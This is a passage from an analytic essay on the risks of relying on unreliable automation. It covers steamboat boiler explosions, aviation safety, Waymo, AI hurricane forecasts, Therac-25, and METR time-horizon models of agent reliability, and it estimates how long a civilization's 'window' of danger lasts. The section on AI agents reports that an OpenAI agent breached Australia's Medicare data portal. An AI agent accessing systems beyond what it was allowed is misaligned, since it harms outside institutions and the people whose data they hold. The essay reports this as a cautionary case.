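In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (1994), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared this history with modern software and warned that computers were rapidly coming to control dangerous equipment. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes how engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder and how strong an engine's materials are, but learned much less about how pressure builds up in a boiler, how corrosion weakens it or why it bursts.

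One likely reason is that a poor engine cost its owner money every day in fuel and lost speed, so improvements paid for themselves and anyone could see whether they worked. A weak boiler could run well for months, and when it burst, the cause was hard to establish because the explosion scattered the evidence and often killed the witnesses.

People had bad theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others blamed electricity. In 1830, after an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water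 into a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed that doing so caused explosions.

The experiments ended in 1836, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. Langlois and colleagues suggest that wider understanding came only in 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. Researchers therefore had some of the answers for thirteen years before the people running the boilers had much chance to read them.

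Boatmen knew that low water in the boiler was dangerous. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A separately powered pump solved this problem, but it became common only in the years just before 1852.

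Engineers also had reasons to disable safety devices. A boat that lost power in a swift current could hit the shore or another vessel, and a burst of extra steam might save it. Some engineers disabled the safety valve because it would release that steam. In the 1850s the Treasury Department had an automatic warning device installed on hundreds of boats to protect passengers from careless engineers. The device apparently did not work well, and Bernhardt describes how engineers resisted it as a nuisance and a threat to their control of the machinery until the government gave it up in the early 1860s.

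### What inspection achieved

Congress first regulated boilers in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but set no standard for them, and the inspector's only income was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, a weakness of liability that the earlier cost example would predict. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on safety.

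The law of 1852 was much stronger. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes weak metal without causing a steam explosion. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case. Western owners backed the change, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. Licensing may also have helped owners who wanted qualified engineers but would have had higher costs than their rivals if they alone had insisted on them.

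Langlois and colleagues estimated the law's effect by projecting the earlier trend forward. Their projection gives about 131 explosions for the actual traffic between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The new pumps and better water gauges, which came into use at about the same time, may explain some of the difference.

Historians disagree about how to interpret this record. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), John Burke treats the explosions as a failure of unregulated business that Congress finally corrected, persuaded by public outrage and scientific advice. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was becoming safer long before the government intervened effectively. They credit thousands of small improvements by craftsmen, and perhaps a shift towards boats with fewer owners, each of whom had more reason to supervise the crew. Both accounts fit the table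 above, since the rate of explosions was already falling before regulation became effective, while the number of explosions began to fall only afterwards.

The 1852 law covered passenger boats but not factories. The figures usually quoted for 1905 are 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain and 383 in the United States. America had about twice as many people, so its death rate per person was about 14 times as high. A comparison per boiler would be fairer and might show a smaller gap. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science, but the two countries applied it differently. British insurers and associations of steam users had inspected boilers since the 1850s, and from 1882 the government held inquiries into explosions.

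In 1905, a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts factory killed 58 people. *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes how the state set up a board that published boiler rules in 1908. The society issued its own code in 1915, almost a century after the explosion on the *Washington*, and most states and Canadian provinces later made it law.

### Flying, and what counts as safe

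Commercial flying became safer at about the same pace as steamboats did before 1852, but the improvement lasted much longer. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the risk as passenger deaths per boarding, or the chance that a passenger will die on a given flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the worldwide figures from Barnett's research with Jan Reig Torra.

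| Period | One passenger death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and ended 39 times lower than it began. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision warning systems, extensive training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. The improvement is uneven from year to year. *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*, a summary by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, counts seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, up from one in 2023.

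Institutions also affect safety. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–22 the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the third group as in the first. Airlines in both groups buy most of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so differences in the aircraft can hardly explain so large a gap.

Whether people started flying too early depends on the alternatives. In 1977, there were 0.0335 deaths per million vehicle-miles on American roads, or about one death for every 30,000 car journeys of 1,000 miles. The risk of dying on a flight in that decade was about one in 350,000. The comparison is rough, since a car may carry several people and the flight figures are worldwide, but a long flight was already much safer than the same trip by road.

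Steamboats raise the same difficulty. Langlois and colleagues mention reasons to think that stagecoaches were considerably more dangerous than steamboats, so a traveller who switched to a steamboat may have been safer at once, even with an unreliable boiler. But river traffic grew so fast that many of the journeys must have been ones people would not have made by coach, and those added to the danger.

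| Machine | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers on western steamboats | first deadly explosion, 1816 | law that brought effective inspection, 1852 | 36 |
| American boilers generally | first deadly steamboat explosion, 1816 | ASME code, 1915 | 99 |
| Airliners | one death per 350,000 boardings, 1968–77 | one per 13.7 million, 2018–22 | about 48 |

These figures are the times each machine took to become much safer. They equal the length of the unreliable phase only if the machine was too dangerous for its job throughout, which is doubtful for airliners. For steamboats, the phase could have lasted anywhere from zero to 36 years, depending on whether one compares them with stagecoaches or with boilers tested by an inspector.

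### Driverless cars

Waymo's service is the clearest recent case of waiting for reliability. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. It operated in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

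Good evidence about injuries arrived before most of this growth. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of the first 7.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, less than 3% of the distance they had covered by mid-2026. The cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The latest peer-reviewed study covers 56.7 million miles and, according to eWeek, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

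In September 2026, Waymo published its own analysis of 270 million miles driven by its cars in five metropolitan areas. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, according to the company. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that they had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

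*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving new cars with modern driver assistance. The age of the cars evidently explains little of the difference, which partly answers the objection that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features.

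The evidence is weaker for deaths. At the American average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The cars also all run closely related software, so a single fault could stop or misdirect every car at once, and we can't learn much about that risk from these figures.

Waymo seems to have crossed the safety threshold for injuries before it grew large. It had strong reasons to wait. Anyone can trace a crash to the company whose car was in it, and regulators can revoke that company's permit. Passengers could also call an ordinary taxi, so nobody urgently needed a driverless one. Merchants on the Mississippi had no comparable alternative for sending goods upstream, and they accepted far greater danger.

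Americans don't yet depend on Waymo. They drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars covered about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or roughly one of every 15,000 miles driven in that period. If the service stopped tomorrow, its passengers would be late, but they could still take a bus or taxi. If cities let those disappear, people would depend on Waymo, and its safety record so far would not show how well cities could cope if the whole fleet failed.

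### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and people still issue the forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Keeping people in charge may make forecasts less accurate. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared forecasts from the first part of the 2026 season. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. If an official five-day forecast were off by 200 miles, one that was 30% better would be off by 140, which could spare one city a needless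 evacuation or give another city more warning.

But a model that learned from past storms could fail on one unlike any of them, and its better average accuracy would not reveal this. Forecasters who also consult models based on the physics of the atmosphere have some chance of noticing. With every storm, forecasters also learn within days which forecast was right, while people who build dams or reactors can wait decades for such feedback.

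### Restraint that wore off

People may put off depending on a machine only until they feel safe. In 1994, Leveson attributed the small number of computer-related accidents to engineers' restraint in letting computers control dangerous equipment. She added that this use of computers was growing dramatically as its economic benefits became clear.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical interlocks that blocked a dangerous dose whatever the software did. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, some of it adapted from those models. The earlier models' good safety record had depended partly on the interlocks, so it was poor evidence that the software was safe on its own.

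Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still believed that software does not fail. In medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons, software often replaces the standard hardware backups and often controls the ones that remain. Most of the software in these critical functions is conventional. AI has made mistakes in hospitals too. The sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases, but doctors could still examine the patient and overrule it, a protection that patients under the Therac-25's beam did not have.

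### AI agents at work

People now use AI agents heavily even though the agents often fail. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

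Using an agent that fails more than half the time can still make sense. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher always tries the agent first, checks its work and redoes the failures. Redoing failures takes an average of 0.54 × 3, or 1.62 hours per task, in addition to the checking time. Ignoring its price, the agent is worth using if checking takes less than 1.38 hours. At March's success rate, the limit was 0.69 hours.

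This calculation assumes that researchers catch every failure. As long as that is roughly true, they are supervising the agents, and low reliability wastes time and money but does little harm. If they stopped checking, more than half of these tasks would go wrong unnoticed. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that people have crossed the trust threshold too early. But as the agents improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining work, which gives people a growing reason to check less.

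Supervision can also fail to protect outsiders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Medicare had not put the agent in charge of anything, so even an institution that waits for reliable AI can still be harmed by unreliable AI that others run.

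### Disasters small enough to learn from

These cases are not a fair sample. We know a great deal about steamboat boilers because they killed so many people that Congress commissioned reports. A machine that its makers held back until it was safe would have left fewer accidents to study and fewer books about it, so counting famous examples makes people look more reckless than they are. The cases of waiting are recent, so we don't yet know whether the restraint will last. In 1994 engineers could have cited their restraint with computers as proof that people wait.

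Despite these biases, it seems plausible that people waited for reliability where the old method worked well and they could easily trace a failure to whoever caused it, and that they did not wait where the new machine met an urgent need and its victims had little hope of compensation. Another civilization might face either situation, or both at once in different parts of its economy, as Americans do.

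None of the failures could have ended a civilization. The explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people, but the country survived and could still change the law. Hunter, whom Bernhardt quotes, judged that the deaths were not excessive given what steamboats brought to the West.

Learning of this kind takes many failures. Steamboat boilers had exploded at least 233 times before Congress passed an effective law. If each explosion had carried a 1% chance of destroying civilization, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99²³³, or about 10%. A society that learned this slowly about its most dangerous machines would probably not survive long enough to make them safe.

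People may be more careful when they know the stakes are high. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that the designers of nuclear command systems averted catastrophe by using conservative methods and keeping software out of critical functions. This is limited evidence that caution works, because we could only be reading about it in a world where no catastrophe happened. The Soviet Union had just as much to lose, yet it relied on a satellite warning system that mistook sunlit clouds for missiles.

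## How long the phase would last

The danger of a phase of unreliable automation depends partly on how long it lasts, which depends on how quickly the machines improve. The simplest case is a single task of fixed length, because researchers have measured how fast AI agents are improving at such tasks.

### A one-hour task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives agents more than 200 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of these tasks and records how long they take. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that when agents complete a task, they are usually several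 times faster than people.

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, with a larger set of 228 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that this update replaced, and reports that growth is still exponential for some capabilities. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the current doubling time, and seven months is a cautious alternative.

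An agent that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out how much further it has to go. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's data roughly fit a constant hazard rate. For every minute of work that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T*(*p*) is the length of task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then

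*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For 99% success, the formula gives a *T* of about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks can therefore complete 99% of tasks that take a person 52 seconds. To complete 99% of one-hour tasks, the agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours, which takes 6.1 doublings. For 99.99%, it needs a horizon of 6,931 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time human work, which takes 12.8 doublings. Each additional nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings.

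| Success rate on the same task | Doublings after 50% | Years, doubling every 4 months | Years, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 99.99% | 12.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The window is usually shorter than these lags, because people rarely hand important work to a machine that fails half the time. If they hand over a task at 95% reliability and it becomes safe at 99.99%, the window lasts nine doublings, or three years at the four-month rate. In the earlier cost example, it lasts about nine months. Even if safety requires at most one failure in a billion tasks, a window starting at 95% lasts 25.6 doublings, or eight and a half years. These periods are short compared with those for earlier machines, but the estimates depend on a model that its inventor has since abandoned.

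### Ord's correction

Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, in which a number *k* describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their *k* was hardly different.

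A falling hazard helps with very long tasks, but it also means that failures cluster near the beginning, so an agent will still fail some very short tasks. The number of doublings needed for a given reliability is the constant-hazard figure divided by *k*. With *k* at 0.6, an agent needs 10.2 doublings to go from 50% to 99% reliability, and 21.3 to go from 50% to 99.99%.

METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, for which METR gives the formula

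*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.8, reaching 99% success takes 8.3 doublings and reaching 99.99% takes 16.6. Fitted slopes vary from model to model. GPT-5 has a slope of about 1.11 on METR's older data, which lowers the figures to 6.0 and 12.0.

| Curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Doublings from 50% to 99.99% | Years to 99.99%, 4-month doubling | Years to 99.99%, 7-month doubling |
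|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, slope 1.11 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Constant hazard | 6.1 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 8.3 | 16.6 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 10.2 | 21.3 | 7.1 | 12.4 |

The data don't determine which curve to use. Ord reports that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, but that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty. If the horizon doubles every four months, the predicted dates for a machine reaching 99% differ by 17 months, and the gap widens with each further nine. An extra nine takes 3.3 doublings if the hazard is constant, 4.2 on the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, and 5.5 on the Weibull curve.

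METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. If so, the lag would stay the same from one generation of models to the next, but its length would still be unknown.

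METR observes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and one of its alternative fits caps success at 99.5% however short the task. If models have such a minimum rate of random failure, and it doesn't drop as their horizons grow, no number of doublings will take them to 99.99%. METR also mentions research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Organisations cope with such errors by having people check one another's work.

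### One task or many

Every curve in the table describes a collection of different tasks. METR never observes one task at several lengths, so a fall in the hazard could come from the mix of tasks rather than from anything that happens during them. Suppose half the tasks have a high hazard and half have a low one, and each task's hazard is constant. Most of the attempts that survive for a long time will be at low-hazard tasks, so the average hazard among survivors falls even though no attempt gets safer as it goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

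Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how reliably a model completes them. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a time-horizon curve does not determine the hazard within a task. The same log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 can come from tasks on which the hazard falls (*k* = 0.8), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* = 2). The length of the window depends on which of these holds. If better models stretch the time scale, so that a two-hour task becomes as hard as a one-hour task used to be, then a given task needs 12.8/*k* doublings to go from 50% to 99.99% success.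 That is 15.9, 12.8 or 6.4 doublings for the three values of *k*. At one doubling every four months, the lag is between 2.1 and 5.3 years.

Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. Zhao compared how often a model succeeds once with how often it succeeds twice, and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the comparison suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. For tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed a rising hazard. Zhao also lists assumptions that the data can't verify, such as independence between attempts. A rising hazard might mean that an agent's errors compound, or only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a person needs.

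A rising hazard would, surprisingly, shorten the wait for a machine to master a single task, since mastery would take fewer doublings. But running a power grid is more like a collection of tasks, and a controller's overall success rate can't reach 99.99% until it handles nearly all of the hard ones. So the longer lags in the table are a better guide to critical functions than the lag for a single task.

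With a doubling time between four and seven months, the lag from 50% to 99.99% reliability could be anywhere from two to twelve years. Any single date a forecaster names within that range depends mostly on which curve they chose.

### Test tasks and real work

The calculation also holds only if horizons keep growing well past the lengths METR has measured reliably. An agent with a constant hazard needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours to complete 99% of one-hour tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. People had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the human time for the rest.

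The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning tasks, though it relied on a language model's estimates of how long people would take. Yet a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) argue in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that human time does not convert evenly into difficulty for AI, so going from one hour to two may be a different achievement from going from 50 hours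 to 100.

Real work is messier than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months if both horizons doubled every four months. Naam finds the gap is growing, which would make every lag in the table too short for real work.

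Judgement may improve even more slowly. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Running an air traffic control centre involves many such tasks, but also decisions that nobody can grade until much later.

### From one task to a whole society

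A society's window depends on when people hand over each critical function and on the lag for each one. Suppose a society has 20 critical functions, and each spends three years in its window. If people hand the functions over evenly across 30 years, about two are in the window at any moment, compared with about ten if they hand them all over within six years.

Suppose one society has ten unreliable automated functions at once for six years, and another has two at a time for thirty years. Both accumulate 60 function-years of unreliable automation. If the risks were separate and added up, their total risk would be the same. But a hospital can survive a power cut more easily when the water, roads and telephones still work. The first society is therefore probably worse off, so a shorter phase isn't necessarily safer.

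Equipment also takes time to replace. A safe controller may need better sensors, or valves that a computer can close gradually. If utilities replace 5% of the remaining old units each year, half of those units will still be running 13.5 years after the safe version goes on sale, and a tenth will be running after 45 years. Slow replacement can also protect a society, because it slows the spread of the unreliable version. The danger is greatest when a utility can install unreliable software overnight on equipment that takes decades to make safe.

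Risk halved about once a decade on steamboats before 1852 and on airliners since 1968. At that rate, the nine halvings of the error rate between 95% and 99.99% success would take 90 years instead of three. The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because deaths in service are a harder test than laboratory scores. Much of the earlier progress also came from rules that people wrote after accidents, and faster computers would not have made those accidents happen sooner. A function that is mostly software and gets prompt feedback might therefore leave its window in a few years. For functions whose safety depends on heavy equipment, new institutions or experience of rare events, a few decades is a more plausible guess. A society would remain in the phase as long as enough of those functions were in their windows at the same time, and delegating more work to machines could add new ones.

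### AI that improves AI

All of these estimates would shrink if AI sped up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

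If the four-month doubling time fell to two months and stayed there, a machine with a constant hazard would go from 50% to 99.99% reliability in 2.1 years instead of 4.3. Doublings that kept getting faster would eventually have a larger effect. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the same improvement would take 2.5 years, but any number of doublings would fit into 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year.

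But METR measured the acceleration in capability, and reliability may not keep pace. Faster research would also bring many functions to the trust threshold at about the same time, as in the society that handed over 20 functions in six years. Better AI could design safer valves and write the proofs for their software, but factories would still have to make the valves and crews would have to fit them. After a very fast takeoff, a society could therefore still be using mediocre controllers even though excellent ones were available.

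### How deadly a short phase would have to be

Suppose a civilization in the window faces a constant hazard rate *h* of permanent collapse per year, and the window lasts *L* years. Its chance of surviving is

exp(−*hL*)

For fewer than one civilization in 1,000 to survive, *hL* must exceed 6.9. If the window lasts ten years, *h* has to be 0.69, which is a 50% chance of collapse each year. If it lasts a hundred years, the chance has to be about 7% each year. For only one civilization in a million to survive, *hL* must be twice as large.

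| Length of window | Yearly chance of collapse if half survive | If 1 in 1,000 survive | If 1 in a million survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 years | 7% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 21% | 37% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 7% | 13% |

The short windows that follow from Ord's model are therefore poor filters. For a three-year window to be a strong filter, a civilization in it would need a 90% chance of destroying itself every year. Much lower rates could still be appalling for any one civilization, since a 7% yearly chance over ten years would destroy half of those that enter.

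Earth's record is a weak check on a hazard of 7% a year. If Earth's window opened by 1983, the year of the Soviet nuclear false alarm, humanity has spent 43 years in it, and the chance of lasting that long at that rate is about 5%. Survival alone is weak evidence against the rate, because only survivors can look back at the record. But a hazard that high should also cause many disasters that fall just short of ending a civilization, and survivors could see those.

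The formula also uses the same hazard for every civilization. Suppose half of them are reckless, with an *h* of 1, and half are careful, with an *h* of 0.1. After ten years, hardly any of the reckless ones remain, but 37% of the careful ones do, so 18% of all civilizations survive. Putting the average hazard of 0.55 into the formula would give 0.4%. The window is therefore a much weaker filter than the average hazard suggests. The same effect makes the hazard appear to fall in METR's mixture of tasks.

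### Whether the danger falls afterwards

Surviving the phase matters most if life is safer afterward. Philosophers and economists have debated whether it would be, using Sagan's phrase "time of perils". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six, and thought that humanity could bring the risk down to a very low level if it got through. His estimate is equivalent to a risk of about 0.18% a year. For only one civilization in 1,000 to survive a hundred-year phase, the annual risk would have to be about 38 times higher.

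The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he calculates that if the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would then extend that by just one century. The case for giving this period overwhelming importance depends on later risk being very small, and he finds the arguments for that weak.

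A civilization that faces a 1% risk to its survival in each year of a 30-year phase has a 74% chance of getting through. If the annual risk then falls to 0.1%, its chance of surviving both the phase and the next thousand years is 27%. If the risk falls to 0.001%, that chance is 73%. Reliable machines would remove one source of risk, but people could still use them as weapons, and their reliability might make them better weapons.

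Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that risk can rise with technology at first and decline later, because richer societies value survival more relative to extra goods and so spend a larger share of their income on safety. If the danger comes from remaining at a perilous level of technology, faster growth gets a society past it sooner and lowers the total risk. For unreliable automation, this holds only if faster growth shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. A society that cuts the period from ten years to five but triples its yearly risk from 1% to 3% lowers its chance of survival from 90% to 86%.
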